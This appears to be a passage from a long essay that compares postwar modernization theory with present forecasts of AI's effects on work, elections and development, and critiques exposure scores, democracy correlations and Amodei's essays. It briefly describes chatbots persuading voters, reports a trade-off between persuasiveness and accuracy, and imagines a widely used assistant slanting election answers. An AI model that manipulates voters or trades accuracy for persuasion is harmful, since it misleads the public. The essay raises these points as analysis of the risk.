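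Lerner also had no data on empathy in the West, so readers of his book were comparing Middle Easterners with a modern society he had not measured, as the survey researcher Herbert Hyman pointed out in 1963. Hyman, whom Adalet quotes, wondered what would happen if Lerner found "a lot of immobile personalities" in the United States or Britain. Adalet also argues that the interview favoured people who were used to giving opinions to strangers. One man in Istanbul complained that the questionnaire treated human nature as "a calculating machine". The Chief's answer about managing Turkey may have shown modesty rather than a lack of imagination.

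None of this proves Lerner's forecasts false. Tipps cautioned that a theory's origins can help explain its errors but cannot prove them, and that any replacement would have its own biases. Lerner was right that radios, roads and wage work would spread, and many people in poor countries did want them. The habit of ranking countries along one line outlasted his book. Wilkins found that in 2009 the US Agency for International Development still described Middle Eastern countries as ranging "from those in the early stages of nation building to formal democracies".

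### Exposure scores from American job descriptions

Economists who forecast AI's effects on work often begin with an exposure score, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist. Many scores are based on O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks and abilities in American occupations. To use these scores abroad, researchers match occupations across countries and usually assume that people with the same job title do the same work.

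The International Monetary Fund used scores of this kind in January 2024, when it estimated that 40% of jobs worldwide were exposed to AI, with 60% exposed in advanced economies and 26% in low-income countries. The difference came from each country's mix of occupations. A secretary in Malawi got the same score as one in Minnesota, even if the one in Malawi worked mostly on paper.

Lewandowski, Madoń and Park (2025), in *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development*, dropped that assumption. They adjusted an existing American exposure score using surveys that ask workers what they do on the job, including the OECD's survey of adult skills. Their estimates cover 108 countries with about 89% of the world's employment. Workers in low-income countries were less exposed than those in high-income countries by about 0.8 of the standard deviation among American workers. Most of this gap arose because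 workers in the same occupation do different tasks in different countries.

An American score therefore tends to overstate exposure where offices have few computers. The correction is needed most in poor countries, but it is also weakest there, because many of them had no suitable survey and the three economists had to predict their workers' tasks from other information.

In 2025 the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, instead used almost 30,000 task descriptions from Poland's classification of occupations. It estimated that one worker in four worldwide has a job with some exposure to generative AI. The Polish descriptions are a useful check on the American ones, though they still come from one fairly rich country. How well any exposure score predicts job losses is a separate problem.

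### Readiness and adoption rankings

Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, ranks governments by how ready they are to use AI in public services. Its 2024 index covered 188 governments with 40 indicators and put the United States first. The indicators included whether a government had published an AI strategy and the number of technology companies in the country worth over a billion dollars. These are reasonable signs of capacity, but a health ministry can use AI in a country without such companies, and a government may not carry out the strategy it publishes.

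Microsoft estimated the share of working-age people in each country who used generative AI in the second half of 2025, using its own data adjusted for differences in devices, internet access and population. The United Arab Emirates ranked first with 64%, followed by Singapore with 61%. The United States, which leads the world in building AI, came 24th with 28%. The top of the scale need not be Western, but a forecaster still repeats Lerner's mistake by assuming that everyone lower down is on the way there. Dario Amodei likewise treats refusal as lateness when he worries about an "opt-out problem", in which people who refuse AI's benefits fall behind.

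Data on what people do with AI allow a better comparison. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that coding accounted for more than half of the use of its model Claude in India, against about a third worldwide. Countries with higher use per head had a wider mix, with more education and science. Countries may begin with code and broaden out later, or India's pattern may stay different even as more Indians use AI, because its huge software industry serves foreign clients. Several years of data from India could decide between these explanations, although one American company's data will miss people who use its rivals' products.

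The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) warned in *The Next Great Divergence* (December 2025) that AI could widen inequality between countries after decades of narrowing. The report focuses on Asia and the Pacific, where some countries are among the world's leaders in AI and others still lack reliable electricity and internet access. The UNDP estimates that AI could add about two percentage points to the region's annual growth, but expects countries with weak infrastructure, skills and government to gain much less. It also found that women's jobs are nearly twice as exposed to automation as men's.

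UNDP makes a conditional forecast, since it expects investment and policy to change the result. And some countries really are behind in ways that limit their use of AI. A clinic without electricity, for example, cannot run a diagnostic model. But the divergence UNDP describes is mostly in how much countries gain and lose. Two countries could gain equally from AI and use it for very different ends, as Eisenstadt would have expected, and a forecaster who looked only at the size of the gain would miss that difference.

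### Simulated publics

Some researchers and companies now ask language models to answer surveys in place of people. This is cheap, and it is most tempting where polls are scarce, but those are also the places where models have the least data to learn from.

In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), Tao, Viberg, Baker and colleagues tested five OpenAI models on the ten questions behind Inglehart and Baker's two scales of values and compared the answers with survey data from 107 countries and territories. When the prompt named no country, the models' answers resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Prompting the newer models to answer as a person from a particular country improved the match for 71% to 81% of countries, but not for the rest.

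OpenAI has since replaced those models, so the percentages are out of date. The errors may not always lean toward Western views, either. In *Machine Bias* (2025), Boelaert, Coavoux, Ollion and colleagues found that models' survey answers varied too little between simulated people, and that the direction of the bias changed unpredictably from topic to topic. If they are right, researchers cannot fix a simulated poll by applying the same correction for American bias to every question.

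A model needs checking against real answers from the country being forecast. Lerner sent an interviewer to Balgat, but a company that simulated 1,000 Zambians to forecast how the country would react to AI in schools would have no new evidence from Zambia.

### Do effects appear first where adoption is highest?

The best defence of a Western baseline is that effects appear first where people use a technology most, so a forecaster who ignored early adopters would discard the best evidence available. American data on programmers may be all that anyone has for a year or two. This argument justifies starting with early adopters, but by Microsoft's figures, AI use is more widespread in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore than in the United States.

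It also overlooks effects that come from building and testing AI rather than using it. Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, argue that forecasters should ask who does the work behind AI systems and on whom companies test them. One of their examples is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked on elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017. They say it tested its tools there before using them in Britain and the United States. The Nigerian election did come first, but the Kenyan one came after the 2016 American election, and it is doubtful that the tools changed many votes anywhere.

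Data work is a stronger example. In 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT's release, workers in Nairobi earned less than two dollars an hour labelling descriptions of violence and abuse to help make OpenAI's models safer. Anyone watching only the countries with the most users would have missed this. *Decolonial AI* offers better questions but few forecasts that anyone could score.

Experiments in poorer countries can test whether results from elsewhere hold there. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) studied 640 small-business owners in Kenya and gave some of them an AI adviser over WhatsApp. On average, the adviser made no difference to their businesses. Owners who had been doing well improved by about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. Several earlier studies had found that AI helped the weakest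 workers most, including Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's *Generative AI at Work* (2025), which covered about 5,000 customer-support agents at one company.

Most of those support agents worked in the Philippines, so the results don't show that AI narrows gaps in rich countries and widens them in poor ones. The task probably explains more than the country does, because an agent can send a suggested reply as it stands, whereas a shopkeeper has to judge whether advice to cut prices is any good.

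To find out whether the country matters, researchers would have to keep the task and the AI model the same. They could introduce one model in call centres in Manila and Manchester in the same year, use American results to predict the effects beforehand, and follow wages and dismissals for several years. Comparing countries at the same level of adoption is not enough, because a country that reaches America's 2025 level of use in 2029 will be using far more capable systems, and its firms will have seen what happened elsewhere, which is Bendix's point about followers.

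Such a test would also have to include people outside formal firms. American researchers can follow millions of workers through payroll records, but more than half of the world's workers have informal jobs, and few of those jobs appear on any payroll. To learn how AI affects a market trader in Lagos or a tailor in Dhaka, researchers will have to interview the same people year after year.

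## Reading a correlation as a forecast

The best-known political forecast of the postwar period, that economic growth would bring democracy, relied on a cross-sectional correlation, which is a relation found by comparing different people or countries at a single time. Researchers often make such comparisons because following the same people for years is slow and expensive.

### Lipset's averages and Cutright's line

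Lipset published his tables in *Some Social Requisites of Democracy* (1959). He divided Europe and the English-speaking countries into a more democratic and a less democratic group, and did the same for Latin America. He then averaged each group's figures for wealth, industry, urbanization and education. The more democratic group came out ahead on every measure, including these four:

| Measure | Europe and English-speaking, more democratic | Europe and English-speaking, less democratic | Latin America, more democratic | Latin America, less democratic |
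|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income per head | $695 | $308 | $171 | $119 |
| People per motor vehicle | 17 | 143 | 99 | 274 |
| Employed men who farm | 21% | 41% | 52% | 67% |
| Literacy | at least 96% in every country | 85% | 74% | 46% |

He also explained why wealth might help. Workers with secure incomes can wait for gradual reform, and a large middle class supports moderate parties. Losing an election matters less in a rich country. Surveys within several countries had found that better-educated people were more tolerant of political opponents.

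But the European half of the table is evidence about keeping democracy, not gaining it. To count as "more democratic", a European country needed unbroken democracy since the First World War and no major anti-democratic movement in the previous 25 years. A country that became a democracy in 1946 could not qualify, however rich it was. For Latin America, Lipset required only more or less free elections during most of the period since the First World War. The less democratic European countries were nearly twice as rich as the more democratic Latin American ones, so income alone could not separate more democratic countries from less democratic ones.

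His forecasts for particular countries were cautious. He called the outlook for democracy in Asia and Africa "bleak" and thought Israel, Japan, Lebanon, the Philippines and Turkey had the best prospects. Turkey's army seized power the next year, President Marcos imposed martial law on the Philippines in 1972, and civil war broke out in Lebanon in 1975. India, which he left off the list, had a better democratic record than any of these three.

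The sociologist Phillips Cutright replaced the two groups with a scale. In *National Political Development* (1963), he gave each of more than 70 countries up to three points a year for 21 years. Packenham (1966) quotes the rules in *Political-Development Doctrines in the American Foreign Aid Program*. A country earned two points for a parliament in which minority parties held at least 30% of the seats, or one point for a parliament that had parties but didn't meet that threshold. It earned another point if its chief executive had won a competitive election, or half a point if the executive had neither won such an election nor inherited the office.

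Cutright then compared the totals with an index of communications that included newspapers, mail and telephones. He drew a regression line, the straight line that best fits the points on a graph. A country above the line was politically "ahead" of its communications, and one below was "behind". He expected countries off the line to come under pressure to move toward it by changing either their politics or their economy.

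This was a forecast, but Cutright had not observed any country returning to the line. His scoring could not have shown a return, because he added up each country's scores over all 21 years. A country that was democratic for the first ten years and a dictatorship afterwards would get the same total as one that was a dictatorship first and democratic for the last ten.

Cutright's scores had other faults. In *Some Conditions of Democracy* (1967), Neubauer objected that Soviet-style parliaments earned points. A one-party state with a parliament and a ruler who had not inherited power would get 1.5 points a year, half the maximum. In *Political Development and Socioeconomic Development* (1968), Needler found that Nicaragua had scored the same as the Netherlands, although the Somoza family ruled Nicaragua as a dictatorship for most of the period. Latin American dictators often reserved seats for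 a tame opposition to impress foreigners, which raised their countries' scores.

### From differences between countries to change within one

Better scores would not have solved the main problem, which Nixon (1960) pointed out early in *Journalism Quarterly*. An earlier researcher had found that literacy correlated at 0.87 with industrialization and at 0.84 with income per head (1 would be a perfect straight-line relation). Nixon called this "a static relationship". He thought Lerner had improved on it by adding a sequence of change, but Lerner had taken that sequence from Western history.

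Most writers treated differences between countries as evidence of how a country changes over time, without commenting on the inference. Needler was unusually open about making it. He hoped that the problems of the more developed Latin American countries would offer "a glimpse into the future of those now less developed".

An invented example shows how such a snapshot can mislead. Four countries double their incomes between 1960 and 1980, but none changes its politics, so each keeps the same score on a democracy scale from 0 to 10.

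| Country | Income per head, 1960 | Income per head, 1980 | Democracy score in both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | $2,000 | 2 |
| B | $2,000 | $4,000 | 4 |
| C | $4,000 | $8,000 | 6 |
| D | $8,000 | $16,000 | 8 |

In 1960, a country with twice the income of another scores two points higher on democracy. A forecaster who knows that A's income will reach $2,000 by 1980 therefore predicts that A will then score 4, as B does in 1960. A's income does reach $2,000, but it still scores 2. The forecasts for B and C fail in the same way. Yet anyone who compares the four countries in 1980 will again find that a country with twice the income scores two points higher, and may repeat the forecast.

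An older cause could have produced this pattern. Perhaps D had a strong parliament and secure property rights in 1800, and these made it both rich and democratic. If so, A could grow richer after 1960 without becoming democratic, because it lacked that history.

Researchers can check for this with country fixed effects. They subtract each country's average from its figures, which leaves only changes within countries. In the example, incomes still vary after the subtraction, but every democracy score becomes zero, so the estimated effect of growth on democracy is zero.

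### Does wealth create democracies or keep them alive?

*Modernization: Theories and Facts* (Przeworski and Limongi 1997) describes two processes that could produce Lipset's pattern. Growth might bring down dictatorships. Alternatively, dictatorships might fall for reasons unrelated to growth, such as a lost war or the ruler's death, and the democracies that replaced them might last only in rich countries.

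The second process is enough to create a strong correlation. Suppose that 2% of dictatorships become democracies each year, whatever their income, and that each year 12.5% of poor democracies collapse but only 0.2% of rich ones. In the long run, the share of democracies in each group will be:

share of democracies = rate at which dictatorships end ÷ (rate at which dictatorships end + rate at which democracies end)

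This gives 2 ÷ 14.5, or about 14%, for poor countries and 2 ÷ 2.2, or about 91%, for rich ones. The gap is large even though growth never made a dictatorship more likely to fall.

The two collapse rates are close to real ones. Przeworski and Limongi studied 135 countries from 1950 to 1990 and left out six that depended mainly on oil. They counted a country as a democracy only if competitive elections filled its main offices. Where income per head was below $1,000 (in 1985 dollars, adjusted for local prices), a democracy had a 12.5% chance of collapsing in any given year. The chance fell steadily as income rose, and no democracy collapsed above $6,055, Argentina's income in 1975. Thirty-two democracies spent a total of 736 years above that level.

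Dictatorships followed a less regular pattern, and no income level could be used to predict when one would become a democracy. Their yearly chance of doing so rose from 0.7% at incomes below $1,000 to 6.4% at incomes between $5,001 and $6,000, then fell at higher incomes. Only 19 of 123 dictatorships developed for long enough to reach $4,115, the income at which a country was as likely to be a democracy as not. Brazil and Portugal became democracies near that level. Spain's dictatorship lasted until income was about $7,400, and Singapore's was still in place in 1990, when income was almost $11,700.

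Even a case that fits the theory may fit it by chance. Taiwan grew very fast from 1961 and held its first competitive presidential election in the mid-1990s. Przeworski and Limongi calculated that if Taiwan's dictatorship had faced a 2% risk of falling each year for reasons unrelated to growth, it would have had about an even chance of falling by 1995.

They also separated countries that were already independent in 1950 from newer ones. An extra $1,000 of income per head raised a dictatorship's yearly chance of falling by about 1.1 percentage points in the older countries but lowered it by 1.9 points in the newer ones. Growth thus did least for democracy in the former colonies, the countries that modernization theorists most wanted to advise.

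Recessions were a better warning sign for democracies than rapid growth, which Lipset had thought would endanger them. Democracies collapsed at a rate of 5.2% a year when their incomes were falling and 1.6% when their incomes were growing.

Boix and Stokes (2003), in *Endogenous Democratization*, replied that there were too few rich dictatorships to judge. By their count, only 35 of the 679 yearly observations above $7,000 came from dictatorships, so one extra transition would change the estimated rate a great deal. Growth might already have turned other dictatorships into democracies at lower incomes, such as $3,000, leaving few to observe above $7,000.

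Boix and Stokes (2003) reran the main model from Przeworski and Limongi's later book and found that higher income made a transition to democracy slightly more likely. When they extended the data back to the mid-19th century, the effect became large, mainly because of Western Europe. In *Democratic Transitions*, Epstein, Bates and colleagues (2006) also found that higher income made countries more likely to leave autocracy. They found that much of the interesting movement was into or out of partial democracy, which is missed when countries are classified only as democracies or autocracies.

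By the time of this dispute, the correlation was hardly in doubt. In *Cross-Country Quantitative Studies of Political Development*, Jackman (2001) reviewed the research and judged the link between development and democracy to be systematic. The studies also all find that democracies survive better in rich countries, but their findings differ on whether growth brings dictatorships down, which anyone forecasting a dictatorship's future needs to know.

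### Fixed effects and delayed effects

In *Income and Democracy* (2008), Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, James Robinson and Pierre Yared used country fixed effects to study data from 1960 to 2000. They found the usual strong correlation between income and democracy across countries, but it almost vanished when they looked only at changes within each country. Countries that grew faster than others had not, on average, become more democratic. They suggested that events centuries ago, such as how Europeans colonized a territory, had set some countries on a path to both wealth and democracy. Country D in the example above has this kind of history.

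Fixed effects can also hide a real influence. If growth takes 50 years to change a country's politics, a study covering 40 years may miss the effect. An average can also hide opposite effects. Cervellati, Jung, Sunde and Vischer reported in 2014 that higher income was associated with more democracy in countries that had never been colonies, but with less in former colonies. This resembles the split Przeworski and Limongi had found between older and newer states.

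In *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover* (2015), the political scientist Daniel Treisman offered an explanation for the delay. He found that higher income did lead to more democracy, but mostly over 10 to 20 years. In the short run, growth helps a dictator stay in office. When the dictator leaves, a richer country is more likely to become democratic. Spain fits this account well. Franco presided over rapid growth until he died in 1975, and the country held free elections in 1977.

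Knutsen, Gerring and colleagues (2019) found, using about two centuries of data, that development was more closely related to competitive elections than to other parts of democracy, such as limits on the executive. A forecaster therefore has to say which part of democracy will change and what event might set off the change. The hope that wealth from AI will spread democracy needs the same two details.

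### Two dates for Chinese democracy

The economist Henry Rowen made one of the few precise forecasts in this field. *The Short March* (1996) predicted that China would become a democracy "around the year 2015". Rowen expected fast growth to continue, and pointed to South Korea and Taiwan, which had become democratic as they grew rich. In 2007 he revised the forecast and said he expected the monitoring organization Freedom House to rate China "Partly Free" by 2015 and "Free" by 2025.

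Inglehart, whose surveys found that values move in parallel, and the political scientist Christian Welzel made a similar forecast in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005). They expected China to become a liberal democracy within about two decades. They argued that economic development gives people resources and makes them want more freedom, which puts pressure on rulers.

The economic part of these forecasts came true. China grew faster than Rowen had assumed and became an upper-middle-income country. But Freedom House still rated it "Not Free" in 2015 and in 2025, with a score of 9 out of 100 in 2025. In 2018 the Chinese parliament removed the two-term limit on the presidency, moving politics in the opposite direction from the forecast.

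China's case alone can't show whether growth helps democracy on average. In Przeworski and Limongi's data, dictatorships with per capita incomes above $5,000 became democracies at a rate of about 5.7% a year. At that rate, a dictatorship still has a 31% chance of lasting 20 years, so China's may be one of those that lasted. The forecasters were wrong to predict a date for democratization from a modest yearly probability.

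Defenders of modernization theory can also point to Treisman's delay. Xi Jinping has led China since 2012, and on this account the growth of the past 40 years may affect politics only after he leaves. This defence is reasonable, but it needs a deadline. Someone who believes it could predict competitive national elections within ten years of Xi's departure and admit they were wrong if none take place.

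### From tasks AI could do to jobs lost

Similarly, people who forecast AI's effects on work often rank occupations by exposure score, then treat the ranking as a list of jobs that will disappear.

The best-known ranking comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou and Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI, with Sam Manning and Daniel Rock. The paper counts a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. Human raters and GPT-4 both judged tasks from the O*NET database. By this standard, about 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% had at least half.

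Eloundou and colleagues did not predict how many jobs would be lost. They gave no date, and they did not distinguish tasks where AI helps a worker from tasks where it replaces one. Readers who called these workers "at risk" added the prediction of job loss themselves.

The same exposure score can lead to different job losses. Suppose clerks spend half their time on exposed tasks, giving them an exposure score of 50%, and AI halves the time those tasks take. The office then needs 25% fewer hours for the same output. If customers want no more of its service, it may cut a quarter of the jobs. If lower prices raise demand by a third, it needs as many clerks as before.

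In an older forecast of this type, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated in 2013 that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, "perhaps over the next decade or two". Ten years later the United States had about 20 million more jobs, so a reader who had expected mass unemployment by 2023 would have been badly wrong. Frey and Osborne had estimated what machines could do, not total employment, and their longer deadline runs to 2033.

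#### Employment since ChatGPT

By 2025 economists could compare the exposure scores with employment records. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they found that many workers used chatbots but average pay and hours had barely changed by the end of 2024. They ruled out average effects of more than a percent or two.

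In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, and found a much larger change among young Americans. From late 2022 to mid-2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The declines were mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright rather than to help with them.

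Their method avoids the worst problem of a cross-sectional comparison. They followed employment over time and compared workers within the same firm, so a bad year for a whole company could not produce the result. But other causes remain possible. Technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022. If those firms responded by cutting junior programmers first, the same pattern would appear without AI.

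The economy as a whole showed much less change. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, reported that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had while the internet was spreading. This is compatible with the payroll result, because young people in highly exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce.

In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, combined the 2023 exposure estimates with records of what people use Claude for. Actual use covered only a fraction of the tasks AI could in theory speed up. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022. But young people had become about 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation, a result that was barely statistically significant.

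So far, exposure has been better at predicting who would have trouble getting hired than who would be laid off. Unemployment figures can miss this harm, because a graduate who stays at university or takes a job in a shop does not count as unemployed.

#### Why job losses may still come

Exposure may still turn out to predict job loss, and the losses may come more suddenly than the record so far suggests. Most published evidence concerns models far weaker than today's. A model may save an employee time when it can complete an hour of work, and replace the employee when it can complete a week of it. Early results also come from firms that added a chatbot to existing jobs, and firms can cut more staff once they redesign the work.

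Job losses may also need a trigger, as democracy does in Treisman's account. Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that American employers had shed routine jobs, such as clerical and assembly work, almost entirely during recessions, even though the technology improved throughout. If AI follows that pattern, several calm years would be weak evidence that the jobs exposed to it are safe. The next recession would be a much better test, especially if employers did not rehire clerks and junior programmers as demand recovered.

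### From persuasion to swung elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum published a survey in which experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Close to three billion people were due to vote in that period, and according to the report, AI had made convincing fakes easy to produce.

The first incidents seemed to confirm the warning. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which the liberal leader Michal Šimečka appeared to discuss buying votes, and his party lost. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls that used a copy of President Biden's voice to urge them not to vote in the primary.

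But a fake doesn't necessarily cause the defeat that follows it. Slovak polls had been close, with some putting Šimečka's party behind, and no study has shown that the recording changed the result. Biden easily won the New Hampshire primary even though supporters had to write in his name.

Later audits found less AI content than the warnings had suggested. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI, counted 27 pieces of AI content that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections of 2024, and found no evidence that they had changed a result. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections. Meta has an interest in a low figure, and fact-checkers see only part of what people share.

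Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton looked at 78 cases of AI use in elections that the magazine *Wired* had collected. Half had no deceptive purpose; a candidate might use AI to translate a speech, for example. They argued that in most of the deceptive cases, someone could have made a similar fake cheaply without AI. People who want to believe a false story will often believe it without a realistic video.

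#### What the experiments measure

Experiments on persuasion found larger effects. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,000 Americans talk with chatbots that argued for a candidate in the upcoming 2024 election. A bot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a political advertisement. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by around 10 points.

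In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on almost 77,000 people in Britain. Models were most persuasive when their replies contained many factual claims. Training and prompts that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

These are good experiments, but they measure what happens when somebody agrees to a political conversation with a chatbot. To forecast an election result from them, a forecaster also needs to know how many undecided voters would have such a conversation, whether any change in opinion lasts until election day, and what the other side does.

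Suppose 1% of voters talk to a campaign's chatbot and 4% of those switch to its candidate. Then 0.04% of all votes switch, which moves the gap between two candidates by 0.08 percentage points. Donald Trump's margin in Pennsylvania in 2024 was much larger, at about 1.7 points. A rival campaign with its own chatbot would reduce the net effect.

It is too early to tell from the American midterms of 3 November 2026 whether better models have changed this. Campaigns had begun to use the technology openly. In October 2025, for example, the Republican Senate campaign committee posted an AI-generated video of the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer speaking a quote he had given to a newspaper. Researchers need turnout records and large surveys to find out whether such material affected voting, and these usually appear the following spring or later. A count of deepfakes would be available sooner but would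 not measure that effect.

#### Where elections may be vulnerable

AI is more likely to swing an election if voters choose to consult it. The audits of 2024 counted fakes that spread in public, so they could not have detected any slant in the private answers that chatbots gave to millions of users. Such a slant could reach far more people than a campaign's own bot, and a rival candidate might not find out in time to respond.

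If a fifth of voters consulted the same assistant and its answers led a net 1% of them to switch from one candidate to the other, 0.2% of all votes would switch and the gap between the candidates would move by 0.4 percentage points. That is more than Joe Biden's 2020 winning margin in Georgia (0.24 points) or Arizona (0.31 points).

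## Expecting good outcomes, or bad ones, to come together

Forecasters often expect the outcomes they hope for, or the ones they fear, to arrive together, and leave out mixed results. For example, an AI assistant that tilts an election might also catch some voters' cancers early. In *Liberal America and the Third World* (1973), Packenham summed up the hopeful version as "all good things go together". He had found this assumption in American foreign aid policy, where officials expected aid to bring growth, along with equality, stability and democracy.

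Huntington had used the same phrase in 1968. He thought Americans believed in "the unity of goodness" because their own country had enjoyed prosperity, social well-being and political stability at the same time.

People assume a package when they expect several outcomes to come together, without necessarily explaining why. An example is "A modern Egypt will be literate and democratic." If they say that one outcome helps produce another, they are making a causal claim, which can include a mechanism, as in "Literacy weakens dictators because people who can read find it easier to organize." A researcher can check whether people who could read did organize.

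The chance of getting both outcomes depends on how they are related. Suppose a forecaster gives a country a 70% chance of fast growth and a 70% chance of democracy. If the forecaster also gives a 70% chance of getting both, that assumes they always come together. The chance of both is 49% if they are unrelated, and 40% if they conflict as much as those figures allow.

The charter of the Alliance for Progress called for economic growth of at least 2.5% a year per person, fairer incomes, land reform and stronger democracy. Latin American incomes per person grew at about that rate over the 1960s. But between 1962 and 1964, soldiers overthrew governments in Argentina, Peru, Guatemala, Ecuador, the Dominican Republic, Honduras, Brazil and Bolivia.

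### Growth and disorder

In *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (1963), the economist Mancur Olson argued that rich countries may well be stable, but the growth that makes them rich can unsettle them. Fast growth moves people between regions, trades and classes, and loosens their ties to village, caste and family. The losers have an obvious grievance. Some of the winners have one too, because their new money has not yet brought them social standing or political power.

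Growth can even leave most people worse off for a time. In a hypothetical village, ten households each earn $100 a year. A new mill raises the incomes of two households to $400 but hurts the weaving trade of the other eight, whose incomes fall to $90. Average income rises 52%, but eight of the ten households are poorer.

Olson did not claim that growth must end in revolution, and he thought a sudden decline could be destabilizing for similar reasons. In the later record, democracies collapsed about three times as often when incomes were falling, which supports his point about decline better than his point about growth.

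Huntington added political institutions to the argument, first in *Political Development and Political Decay* (1965) and then in *Political Order in Changing Societies*. He wrote that "modernity breeds stability, but modernization breeds instability", and set out his reasons as three ratios:

1. Social mobilization ÷ economic development = social frustration
2. Social frustration ÷ mobility opportunities = political participation
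3. Political participation ÷ political institutionalization = political instability

Social mobilization means that people move to towns, learn to read, follow the news and come to want more than their parents had. If the economy cannot supply what they want, they become frustrated. Some can escape this frustration by changing jobs or moving up, and the rest turn to politics. Whether their demands lead to disorder depends on how well parties, parliaments and civil services can absorb them.

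Putting the three ratios together gives:

instability = mobilization ÷ (development × mobility × institutionalization)

When new schools and radio stations double mobilization, instability doubles if nothing else changes, but stays the same if economic development also doubles. The same school-building program could therefore be harmless in one country and help bring down the government in another.

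Nobody has measured these quantities in units that can be divided, so the ratios are shorthand for an argument. Huntington's evidence was weaker than his reasoning. He cited figures in which more than nine in ten countries with moderate literacy were unstable, compared with about half of the least literate and a fifth of the most literate. The figures compare different countries at one time, but he read them as the path that one country would follow, much as Lipset's readers had done.

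He concluded, to the discomfort of aid officials, that a strong ruling party, even a communist one, might govern a changing society better than a weak democracy. Critics objected that he valued order too highly and paid too little attention to what governments did with it.

### Industry and military rule in South America

Huntington's argument applied best to countries in the middle of modernization. The Argentine political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell asked why soldiers had taken power in Brazil in 1964 and Argentina in 1966, when these were the most industrial countries in South America. In *Modernization and Bureaucratic-Authoritarianism* (1973), he argued that industry itself had helped cause the coups:

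1. Behind high tariffs, local firms begin to make consumer goods that the country used to import. Profits and wages both rise, and leaders such as Argentina's Juan Perón win the support of factory workers.
2. Local firms run out of new customers. Further growth requires steel, chemicals and machinery, which need far more capital, much of it foreign.
3. Investors want low inflation and wage restraint, but the unions are now strong enough to resist.
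4. Army officers, managers and economists come to see elections as an obstacle. They seize power and shut workers out of politics.

According to O'Donnell, some engineers and managers became impatient with democracy because of their training, although Lipset's readers expected educated people like them to support it.

Evidence against the theory soon emerged. In David Collier's edited volume *The New Authoritarianism in Latin America* (1979), the economist José Serra pointed out that Brazil had been building heavy industry under elected governments in the 1950s. After the coup, its growth came largely from consumer goods such as cars. In Chile, Pinochet cut tariffs, and many factories closed. Colombia and Venezuela faced similar economic problems but kept their elected civilian governments. Argentina, the case O'Donnell knew best, was exceptional because it was the richest democracy to collapse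 in Przeworski and Limongi's data.

His account of the coups therefore fails as a general law. But he stated each link clearly enough for others to test it, and Brazil and Argentina remain strong evidence that industrialization does not always bring democracy.

### Amodei's two essays

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei imagines the five to ten years after AI becomes smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He expects AI to bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in that time. His "dream scenario" for poor countries is economic growth of 20% a year, though he does not expect this by default.

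He does not assume that political progress will come with the other gains. He calls the link between development and democracy "a very loose trend" and recalls that American policymakers wrongly expected trade to make China freer as it grew richer. He sees "no strong reason" to think AI will inherently favour democracy or peace in the way he thinks it will favour health. Rival governments can all use AI, and autocrats will find it especially helpful for propaganda and surveillance.

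He thinks AI might favour democracy everywhere after all if democracies control the most powerful AI through a coalition he proposes. He gives two main reasons.

The first argument is that better lives should promote democracy. Education, well-being and mental health all correlate with lower support for authoritarian leaders, and people want more self-expression once their other needs are met. But a correlation at one point in time may not predict what happens as everyone's life improves. If educated people dislike strongmen partly because they have secure and respected jobs, educating everyone will not have the same effect unless everyone gets such a job. And if growth helps dictators in the short run, as Treisman found, an AI boom might make a dictator more popular within Amodei's five to ten years.

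His other reason is free information. Dictators survive partly by keeping people from learning how many others oppose them. Amodei imagines an AI adviser that no government could block, with the skills of Srđa Popović, a Serbian activist who helped bring down the Yugoslav president Slobodan Milošević in 2000. This is a plausible way to bring down a dictator, but what follows may not be a democracy. Khomeini's cassettes spread information that the Shah could not stop. Members of Popović's movement helped train Egyptian activists before the uprising of 2011. President Hosni Mubarak fell, and two years later the army removed his elected successor.

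#### People who refuse

Amodei describes an "opt-out problem" that could reinforce itself, because people who are bad at making decisions might refuse technologies that would help them decide better. He thinks coercing them would be wrong and proposes improving their understanding of science. He expects the problem to fade, because most people who complain about a new technology end up using it.

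Sherwood News' *Another AI manifesto just dropped* remarked that the biggest obstacle in Amodei's essay seems to be people who don't accept the plan. Amodei has a point about medicine, where refusing a good vaccine can be fatal. But the term "opt-out" implies that AI's benefits come as one package. A mother who understands the technologies well could welcome a malaria vaccine designed by AI, refuse an AI tutor for her children, and vote against police cameras.

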